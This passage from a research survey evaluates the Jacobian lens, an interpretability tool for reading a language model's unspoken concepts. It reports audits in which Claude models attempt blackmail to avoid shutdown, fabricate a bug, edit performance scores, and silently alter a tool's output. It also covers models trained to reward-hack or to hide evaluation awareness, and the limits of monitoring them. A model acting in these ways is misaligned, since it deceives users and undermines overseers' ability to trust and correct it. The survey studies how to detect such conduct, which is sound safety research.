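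The main test measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token on 60 new prompts. On GPT-2 small, the logit lens did better at all 11 layers. Its median rank for the token stayed between 1 and 43, while the J-lens ranked it in the thousands in early layers. On GPT-2 medium, the logit lens did better at 22 of 23 layers, and the two nearly tied at the remaining layer.

This result agrees with the one on Claude, so it doesn't contradict the claim that the J-lens finds intermediate concepts. The GPT-2 study didn't test that claim.

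A second test, closer to the purpose of the lens, measured how much probability each lens gave to the tokens one to five places later. On GPT-2 small, the J-lens did worse by 8 to 9 nats at every distance. A gap of 8 nats means a probability about 3,000 times lower. On GPT-2 medium, the gap grew from 5 nats at one place to more than 7 at five. This result is disappointing if the lens shows what a model is about to say. But the test still measures prediction, so a lens that showed "spider" before the word "eight" would do badly too. The J-lens also has no intercept to bring its scores close to the model's usual output.

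Such scores can be misleading. In one of the study's own checks, keeping only the largest 1% of the entries in each J-lens matrix gave the J-lens the best score at 7 of the 11 layers. Yet across all 60 prompts, this lens produced only nine different top tokens, all fillers such as commas and spaces, which scored well because common tokens are often right.

A coding mistake is unlikely to explain the failure, given the two checks on the code described earlier. Leaving out the first 16 tokens of each text improved the J-lens's average rank in early layers from 8,320 to 1,937, and leaving out 32 improved it to 408. Leaving out early tokens made little difference in Sonnet 4.5, so a few unusual positions seem to distort the average much more in GPT-2. Even the best of these lenses still did much worse than the logit lens.

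Architecture probably contributes as well, because the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. The effect of size is unclear. The gap at later tokens took a different shape in the larger model, but two small models are too few to establish a trend. Small models may also answer few questions that need an unspoken step, which would leave little for the J-lens to find. The most useful next test would be to choose questions that GPT-2 answers correctly and swap the intermediate concepts.

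### Models that reuse their layers

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, tested the lens on models that apply the same layers several times. Ouro-2.6B has 48 layers and runs the whole stack four times. Huginn-0125, which has 3.5 billion parameters, consists of two opening layers, a core of four layers that ran 16 times in these tests, and two closing layers. For comparison, they used the model Nanda's team had studied, Qwen3.6-27B, which has 64 separate layers.

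They treated each use of a layer as a separate layer, giving Ouro 192 virtual layers and Huginn 68, so that the Jacobian is well defined between any two of them. They computed every lens from the same 1,000 Wikipedia texts of 128 tokens, excluding the first 16 positions of each, so differences in text or method can't explain differences between the models.

A lens aimed at Ouro's final output showed only punctuation during the first three loops. To find out why, Wang and Reid used the prompt "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is". They confirmed that both the source and target states contained the concept "Italy", then multiplied the source state by the averaged Jacobian and checked whether "Italy" was still in the result. The middle column of the table gives the cosine similarity between the transported state and the real target state.

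| Model and route | Similarity to the target state | Does "Italy" survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, across 39 layers | 0.19 | Yes |
| Ouro, to the end of the same loop | 0.3–0.5 | Yes |
| Ouro, from loop 2 to loop 3 | 0.31–0.45 | No |

Qwen's averaged Jacobian preserved the concept, even though it reproduced the target state poorly and the lens's top token matched the model's final output only 2% of the time. Between Ouro's loops, the match to the target state was better, but the concept was lost. Overall agreement with a later state is therefore a poor test of whether a lens can find concepts, which is another reason to discount the next-token scores on GPT-2.

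Wang and Reid attribute the loss to Ouro's training, which requires the state at the end of every loop to predict the next token directly. Each loop converts its results into a form close to the output vocabulary, and the next loop converts them back through nonlinear steps that an averaged matrix can't capture. When they fitted a separate lens with the end of each loop as its target, meaningful concepts appeared from the second loop onwards.

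Interventions along these lenses' vectors changed both models' statements and answers, but the effect depended on when they were applied. In Ouro, each loop tends to rebuild the original concept, so an intervention had to continue through every remaining loop. In Huginn, concepts persisted through all 16 repetitions, but an intervention had an effect only within about two repetitions of the lens's target. A researcher who tried one intervention in the wrong place could wrongly conclude that the direction has no role. The number of directions also matters, since in one experiment removing a single direction had no effect but removing ten did.

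The two models also differed in whether they could name a concept that Wang and Reid had injected. Huginn never did in 97 attempts, while Ouro could. When Huginn had computed a concept itself, however, Wang and Reid could redirect it into words 98% of the time. They link the difference between the models to Ouro's training at every loop. That is plausible, but the models also differ in their layers, their loops and the rest of their training, so comparing them can't isolate the cause.

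J-lens vectors affected the behaviour of both looped models, which are much smaller than Qwen3.6-27B. The method therefore doesn't require a model with tens of billions of parameters, although these results don't show whether it works at the size of GPT-2. For the looped models, architecture and training explain the differences better than size does, because whether the same lens worked within Ouro depended on whether it had to cross the end of a loop.

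## What does the Jacobian lens reveal about unspoken reasoning, and what escapes it?

The Jacobian lens can show that a model has recognised a test, a danger or a forgery that its answer doesn't mention. In audits of Claude models, relevant words appeared in the readout before the model had written anything, and removing some of them changed what the model did. But each readout is a list of single tokens, so it breaks longer words into fragments and doesn't show how concepts relate. The lens also misses computations that don't use the J-space. In an independent test on a model trained not to mention recognising an evaluation, the lens did somewhat better than simpler probes overall, but neither method was reliable.

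### Thoughts set by an instruction

Readouts are easiest to check when researchers tell the model what to think about. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the top word in the readout was "orange" over a range of layers. When the model was told to work out 3² − 2 instead, the readout at the same position went from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven" in successively later layers. The copied text was the same in both cases, and without an instruction the target almost never appeared in the readout.

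A word can appear in the readout without the model working on it. Mentioning a concept in the prompt put it in the readout almost as often as telling the model to focus on it. Telling the model not to think about the concept made little difference, but calling it irrelevant to the task made it appear less often. The answer "seven" is harder to explain as a word repeated from the prompt, because the model had to calculate it.

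### Reactions missing from the answer

Gurnee and colleagues also compared Sonnet 4.5 with its base model, the text predictor that further training turned into the assistant. In two prompts that differed only in the dose, a user wrote that their pain was gone after taking 1,000 mg of Tylenol, a standard dose, or 8,000 mg, a dangerous overdose. At the word "is" in "my pain is gone", the assistant's readout contained "safe" for the low dose and "unsafe" and "dangerous" for the high one. The base model's readout contained words such as "pain" and "now" for both. The same pattern appeared in nine prompts that mentioned a bereavement and ten that described a hazard.

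In another experiment, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of goals, such as animal welfare and cheap food, and started its answer with the option it liked less. The word "BUT" became prominent in the readout, yet the model went on to argue for that option in 88% of cases. When they started the answer with a factual error or an obviously wrong choice for someone else, it argued for that answer only 3% of the time. So the lens seems to have shown an objection that the model didn't voice.

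The evidence for self-monitoring is weaker. When the assistant was told not to think about a concept while copying text, its readout included "damn" in 82% of trials and words beginning with "fail" in 93%, compared with 30% and 17% for the base model. Neither appeared when the instruction was to think about the concept. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively interpret this as the model noticing its failure to suppress the thought. But the forbidden concept appeared in nearly every trial, so there were almost no trials with successful suppression for comparison. The researchers acknowledge that the words might therefore come from the instruction itself.

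### Recognising a test

One audit used a fictional scenario in which Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down that day. The lens's readout included "leverage" and "scandal" as the model read the emails about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" as it read the shutdown announcement. Early in the prompt, the readout also included "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model recognised the situation as artificial.

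Gurnee and colleagues tested whether this recognition affected the model's behaviour. They collected 28 tokens related to artificiality, such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation", from readouts on six versions of the scenario. They then removed the corresponding J-lens directions at every token position in the middle and later layers, and ran each version 30 times.

| | Normal model | Directions removed |
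|---|---|---|
| Reasoning states that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs (7%) |

Part of the drop from 71% to 3% is expected, because removing the vectors for "fake" and "scenario" makes the model less likely to write those words even if it still recognises the test. The blackmail result is better evidence because none of the removed vectors stands for blackmail. Chance is also an unlikely explanation for that result, since zero attempts in 180 independent runs would be compatible with a true rate of at most about 2%.

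However, the researchers compared the ablated model only with the unmodified one. Removing 28 unrelated J-lens directions would show whether the effect depends on recognising the test or whether any disturbance of this size makes blackmail more likely. In most of the altered runs, the model still refused on ethical grounds, so its good behaviour didn't depend entirely on recognising the test.

Another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues includes a control of this kind. They trained Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted a task and asked for them, then tested it without interruptions. In 27 test cases, an agent had planted a fake software bug and now had to summarise its progress. Training lowered the average dishonesty score, which runs from 0 to 1, from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 directions related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22.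 Removing them from the untrained model left its score at 0.25, so the ablation doesn't make every model less honest on this task.

The control was less clear on 100 role-play scenarios with hidden instructions to deceive the user. Removing 63 directions raised the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23, but it also raised the untrained model's score from 0.38 to 0.48, so part of the trained model's increase may be a general effect of the ablation.

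### One word with several meanings

In other audits, "fake" appeared for different reasons. Opus 4.5 received forged search results in which Anthropic had closed its interpretability team. The model left them out of its answer, and the lens readout within those results included "fake", "injection" and "fraud". Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model had recognised a prompt injection, which is text planted to manipulate a model.

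When Opus 4.6 was asked to find a bug in some code, it failed and decided to invent one. "Panic" appeared in the lens readout when the model changed course, and "fake" appeared as it began to describe adding the bug. In a different task, the model edited a file of performance scores instead of improving the system, and the readout included "manipulation". When the model replaced a tool's wrong answer with the right one without telling the user, "secret" appeared in the readout just after the wrong answer.

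"Fake" refers to an artificial scenario in the blackmail case, a forged document in the search results, and the model's own fabrication in the coding task. The researchers choose among these meanings by reading the transcript. In the coding task, "fake" could also mean that the model represented the assignment itself as a test.

A ranked list doesn't show how its concepts are bound together. If "dog", "man" and "bite" all appear, a reader can't tell who bit whom. The same problem arises at the end of the blackmail prompt, where the readout included "threatening", "assassination" and "murder". Gurnee and colleagues interpret these words as the model considering coercion, but they would fit equally well if the model represented its own shutdown as an attack.

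Some words may also appear in the readout only because they are related to others. After Sonnet 4.5 had read only "shark" in a list of animals, the readout contained "whale", "fish" and "submarine". When a list had 80 related words, nearly all of them appeared after the model had read the first few. With 80 unrelated words, the readout contained only about six of those already read at any time. The researchers conclude that the model represents a category through many of its members. "Murder" in the blackmail readout might likewise be part of a general idea of threat rather than a separate plan.

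### Traces of trained-in misbehaviour

Audits of ordinary models can't be checked against known misbehaviour, so Gurnee and colleagues also used two models that other researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. One had learned to cheat on programming tasks by exploiting the tests. Its training began with synthetic documents describing such cheats, continued with reinforcement learning on coding tasks, and ended with safety training that only partly removed the behaviour.

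The researchers compared versions from all three stages with a clean baseline on 40 ordinary coding prompts. Half asked for code for the user's own system, and half showed a test that the code had to pass. One prompt asked for a function to check credit card numbers. They started each reply with "I" and counted how often words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" reached the top ten. These words were common in all three altered versions and almost absent in the baseline.

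The words had already appeared after training on the synthetic documents, before the model had practised cheating in reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning strengthened the signal and safety training weakened it. The words' early appearance suggests that the lens partly detects the subject of the training documents, not just an intention to deceive. A useful control would be a model trained on documents that describe the same cheats but condemn them.

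The other test model had learned to seek high scores from the reward models used in training, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this aim. The researchers looked for "reward" and "bias" among the Jacobian lens's top 25 words at the start of the model's replies. Both words appeared even on unrelated prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?". They never appeared in a baseline model without the hidden aim, and the logit lens didn't show them in the test model.

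In both cases, the researchers knew what they were looking for. Someone without that knowledge would have to notice "reward" among ordinary words such as "chat" and "assistant", and realise that it mattered. Comparing the model with a clean version would help, but an auditor may not have one.

### Measuring whether a model recognises a test

Gurnee and colleagues scored the readouts numerically instead of reading them by hand. The score was the average log-probability of "fictional" and "simulation" in the readout minus the average for 100 unrelated words. They compared it with a natural-language autoencoder, which turns an activation into a written description from which another model can reconstruct the activation. Across about 94,000 positions in audits of Opus 4.6, the autoencoder method flagged 198 as showing unspoken recognition of a test.

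On these positions and a sample of others, the lens score had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.853. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Here it measures how well the lens agrees with the autoencoder, another interpretability tool that can also be wrong.

Even a classifier with a fairly high AUC can produce many false alarms when positive cases are rare. Suppose a threshold catches 75% of the flagged positions and raises false alarms on 25% of the others, which is roughly what an AUC of 0.85 allows. Across all 94,000 positions, it would give about 150 correct alarms and 23,000 false ones.

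The score responded to changes that should affect it. It rose when the researchers steered the model towards recognising a test, and fell on all 11 sets of evaluation prompts when they rewrote the prompts to look more like ordinary use. But only 10 of 16 evaluations scored higher on average than real conversations with Claude.

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, built an independent test that labels each prompt by whether the model recognised it as an evaluation. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing models that add the symbol § to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training taught the model to use the symbol without discussing evaluations in its reasoning. The presence or absence of § in the answer served as the label.

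Several results support this label. Telling the model in the system prompt that it was being evaluated raised the symbol's rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 5% to 94%. Telling it that it was not being evaluated lowered the rate to below 1% on every dataset in that comparison. With neither statement, the symbol appeared in nearly all answers to MMLU's multiple-choice questions. The label therefore mostly reflects whether a prompt looks like an exam question, which is easier to recognise than a staged blackmail scenario.

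Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared, at 11 points across the prompt, reasoning and answer. They tested 22 scores that counted lens words related to evaluation or deployment. They also tested ten linear probes, which are directions fitted to examples of the two situations, and an Activation Oracle, a copy of the model trained to answer questions about an activation. All three methods used the original Qwen model, so none could learn what the symbol meant. They all worked best just before the model began to reason. The table gives the AUC at that point for the version of each method with the best median.

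| Prompts | Lens words | Linear probe | Activation Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (user conversations) | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Triggers | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.63 |

The probe did better on BBH, about as well on WildChat and Triggers, and clearly worse on EvalAwareBench. The BBH results are hard to interpret because every prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the symbol with an AUC of 0.97. Without BBH, the medians would be 0.66 for the lens, 0.53 for the probe and 0.56 for the oracle.

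The lens had more chances to do well because there were 22 versions to choose from instead of ten. The choice of words also mattered a lot, since another lens score had a median of only 0.53. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is reliable.

Some errors may not be due to the lens itself. The model may recognise some tests only while it reasons, after the point shown in the table, although the lens did no better overall at later points. Further training might also have changed the model enough to make the original model's averaged Jacobian less accurate. But an auditor would face the same difficulties.

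### Detecting uncertainty

*U-Space* uses J-lens vectors to estimate whether an answer is wrong. It groups words of doubt into four categories: ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. For each category, it averages the J-lens vectors of the category's words and subtracts the average for words of certainty. It then makes the four resulting directions perpendicular to one another and measures how the model's state aligns with them at the end of its reasoning.

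The method rescales the four measurements to form a vector of length 1. It then doubles each one, applies the function $\log(1+e^x)$ and takes the length of the resulting vector as the score. Four equal positive measurements give a score of 2.63, and four equal negative ones give 0.63. A state with one hundredth as much of each component gets the same score, so the score reflects the kind of alignment but not its strength.

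The main test covered three models and four sets of questions. Wrong answers tend to follow longer reasoning, so length alone distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an average AUC of 0.686. To control for this, the study compared only answers of similar length, which reduced this AUC to 0.524. The table shows the other results under the same restriction. Predictive entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, averaged over the reasoning.

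| Model | Lens score alone | Predictive entropy | Both combined | Best other baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0.663 | 0.661 | 0.684 | 0.662 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.667 | 0.689 | 0.710 | 0.691 |
| Magistral 1.1 | 0.676 | 0.626 | 0.683 | 0.636 |

The lens score alone did about as well as entropy on Gemma, worse on Qwen and better on Magistral. Entropy is simpler, since it needs only the model's output probabilities. Combining the two worked best on all three models, so the lens adds information. But at an AUC of about 0.7, many wrong answers still look confident and many right ones look doubtful.

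*U-Space* also displays the mixture of four categories of uncertainty at each token. In an answer about whether Hamlet loved Ophelia, the display shifted from missing information to conflicting evidence as the answer turned to Hamlet's cruelty. The four shares are always positive and add up to one, so the display shows a mixture even when the model has no doubt about a token. The error-detection results don't test whether these categories are correct. Steering the model along the directions made it hesitate on simple questions. This is evidence that the directions affect behaviour, although they come from vectors that promote words of doubt.

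### Concepts longer than one token

The lens has one vector per token, so it can't show a whole word that the vocabulary splits into several tokens. In the audit of the email assistant, only the fragment "black" appeared for "blackmail", and a reader had to guess the rest. "Photosynthesis" appeared as "phot". Adding up the gradients for a word's tokens doesn't fully solve this, because the model chooses the later tokens only after it has written the earlier ones.

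Gurnee and colleagues propose a template lens for a fixed list of about 12,700 common words. For each word $w$, Claude writes short passages that lead up to the word and stop just before it. The researchers average the model's states at the ends of these passages to get $\mu_w$, then compute

$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu),$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the states over all the passages, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. The inverse gives less weight to directions that vary a lot whatever the word. If the variances along two uncorrelated directions are 4 and 1, and the difference $\mu_w-\mu$ is $(2,1)$, the template is about $(0.5, 1)$. The direction with the smaller difference counts for more because it varies less.

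By Stein's lemma, the template would equal an average gradient if transformers met certain assumptions. They don't, so the template lens is closer to a fitted predictor than to a causal lens. Like the tuned lens, it sometimes skips to the answer too early.

The researchers tested both lenses on 126 questions with an unspoken intermediate concept of one to four tokens. The J-lens found single-token concepts well but did much worse on longer ones, even when the researchers averaged its scores over a word's tokens. The template lens worked about equally well at every length. Swaps followed the same pattern. When asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, the model changed its answer from "Russian" to "German" after the researchers swapped the Tchaikovsky and Beethoven templates. Swapping the J-lens vectors of the two names' first tokens didn't produce this change.

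The template lens takes a few hundred forward passes per word, or about 3.8 million for the whole list at 300 per word. This is comparable to the 4.1 million backward passes for a full J-lens on a model with 4,096 dimensions. The template lens also had trouble with simple predictions. At the final layer, its top ten included the model's next word only 67% of the time, even though the test included only words on the list. Some words appeared in its results for many unrelated texts, so the researchers removed them by hand.

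Gurnee and colleagues built an oracle lens to identify whole phrases and tested it on Haiku 4.5. They trained one model to turn any phrase into a template vector, and another, the oracle, to propose phrases for a given activation. They rewarded the oracle when a nonnegative combination of the phrases' vectors came close to the activation. Its phrases included "blackmail him by revealing" in the blackmail scenario and "this dosage be toxic" for the Tylenol overdose.

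These phrases give a method and a target for the blackmail, but they may not solve the binding problem, because the oracle is a language model and tends to produce connected phrases anyway. The reward measures how well the phrases' vectors fit the activation, not whether the activation contains the relation that a phrase expresses. On average, the phrases accounted for 31% of the variance in the activations, after the researchers rescaled them as in the template lens. The method also takes much more compute because it requires training two extra models.

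### Unreadable early layers

In roughly the first third of the layers, J-lens readouts are mostly noise. Either these layers don't yet contain concepts the model could put into words, or they contain them in a form the lens can't read. Errors in the lens are a plausible cause, because the averaged Jacobian has to approximate the most layers when it starts this early.

Gurnee and colleagues looked for a change at this depth without using the lens. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit [country]", they replaced the embedding of the country's name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and gradually changed the proportions. They tested 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences. In early layers, the state moved smoothly from one country's state to the other's. From about 38% of the way through the model, where readouts also become meaningful, it stayed close to one country's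 state and then switched abruptly to the other's.

This suggests that the boundary reflects a real change in the model. But a model can represent two countries in proportion to their shares of a mixture and still represent both in a form it could later put into words, so the experiment doesn't settle whether the lens misses content in early layers. *U-Space* compares the J-lens with a variant called the R-lens, which Blank, Bhatia and Nanda designed to be more faithful in these layers. If a better lens found concepts there, and swapping them changed the answer, the noise would come at least partly from the J-lens.

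### Computation outside the J-space

Even in the layers where the lens works, the model may use information that the readout doesn't show. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 text with lines of similar length and asked it to continue. The model broke its lines at about the right place, so it must have tracked their length, but no numbers appeared in the readout. When they asked for the length directly, numbers appeared and the model answered "46".

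The researchers then swapped every number in the forties for the matching number in the sixties. The direct answer changed to "65", and when the question asked for the first letter of the number, the answer changed from "F" to "S". The position of the line break didn't change. The results were similar across 11 passages. The model therefore seems to be able to track line length without using the J-space, but it can bring the number into the J-space when a question requires it.

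A word can also appear in the readout when the task doesn't depend on it. For a passage in Spanish, "Spanish" appeared whether the model had to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, or continue the text. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" at the question changed the named language to French and the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But the model still continued the text in Spanish and still detected when a French sentence interrupted the passage. Results across eight passages followed the same pattern.

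The swap changed only the states at the question, so the model could still get the language from the passage. The experiment therefore shows which information the model relied on at the question for each task, not all the information it had about the language. Access to the passage doesn't explain why the swap changed the other answers, because the original passage was available for those too.

Gurnee and colleagues describe computation that bypasses the J-space as "automatic." They can't yet predict which tasks will be automatic, and they suggest defining the term as independence from the J-space. Automatic computation then escapes the lens by definition, so an auditor can't use the concept to predict where the lens will work.

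### Using the lens for monitoring

Once its matrices are available, the lens needs little enough compute to be used on many transcripts. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether an automated investigator could use the lens to check 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 was thinking in six transcripts. On four of the transcripts, the investigator did about as well with lens readouts as with descriptions from the natural-language autoencoder.

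On the other two, it scored 4.5 out of 10 compared with 10.0, and 6.0 compared with 9.9. In one, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka late at night, and the model replied in Russian. According to the autoencoder, the model had represented the user as Russian before the word "vodka". The lens showed nothing specifically Russian that early. The comparison favours the autoencoder because the correct answers came from it. The comparison also had no condition in which the investigator read only the transcripts, so it doesn't show how much the lens readouts helped.

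Gurnee and colleagues recommend the lens for selecting transcripts for closer review, but they don't claim that monitoring the J-space is sufficient. Harmful behaviour that training has reinforced often enough might become automatic and no longer use the J-space. The central concept of a plan might not appear clearly in the readout if it has no single-token name. Some readouts also contain words that the researchers can't interpret, which might be noise, fragments of longer concepts or meaningful content that they fail to recognise.
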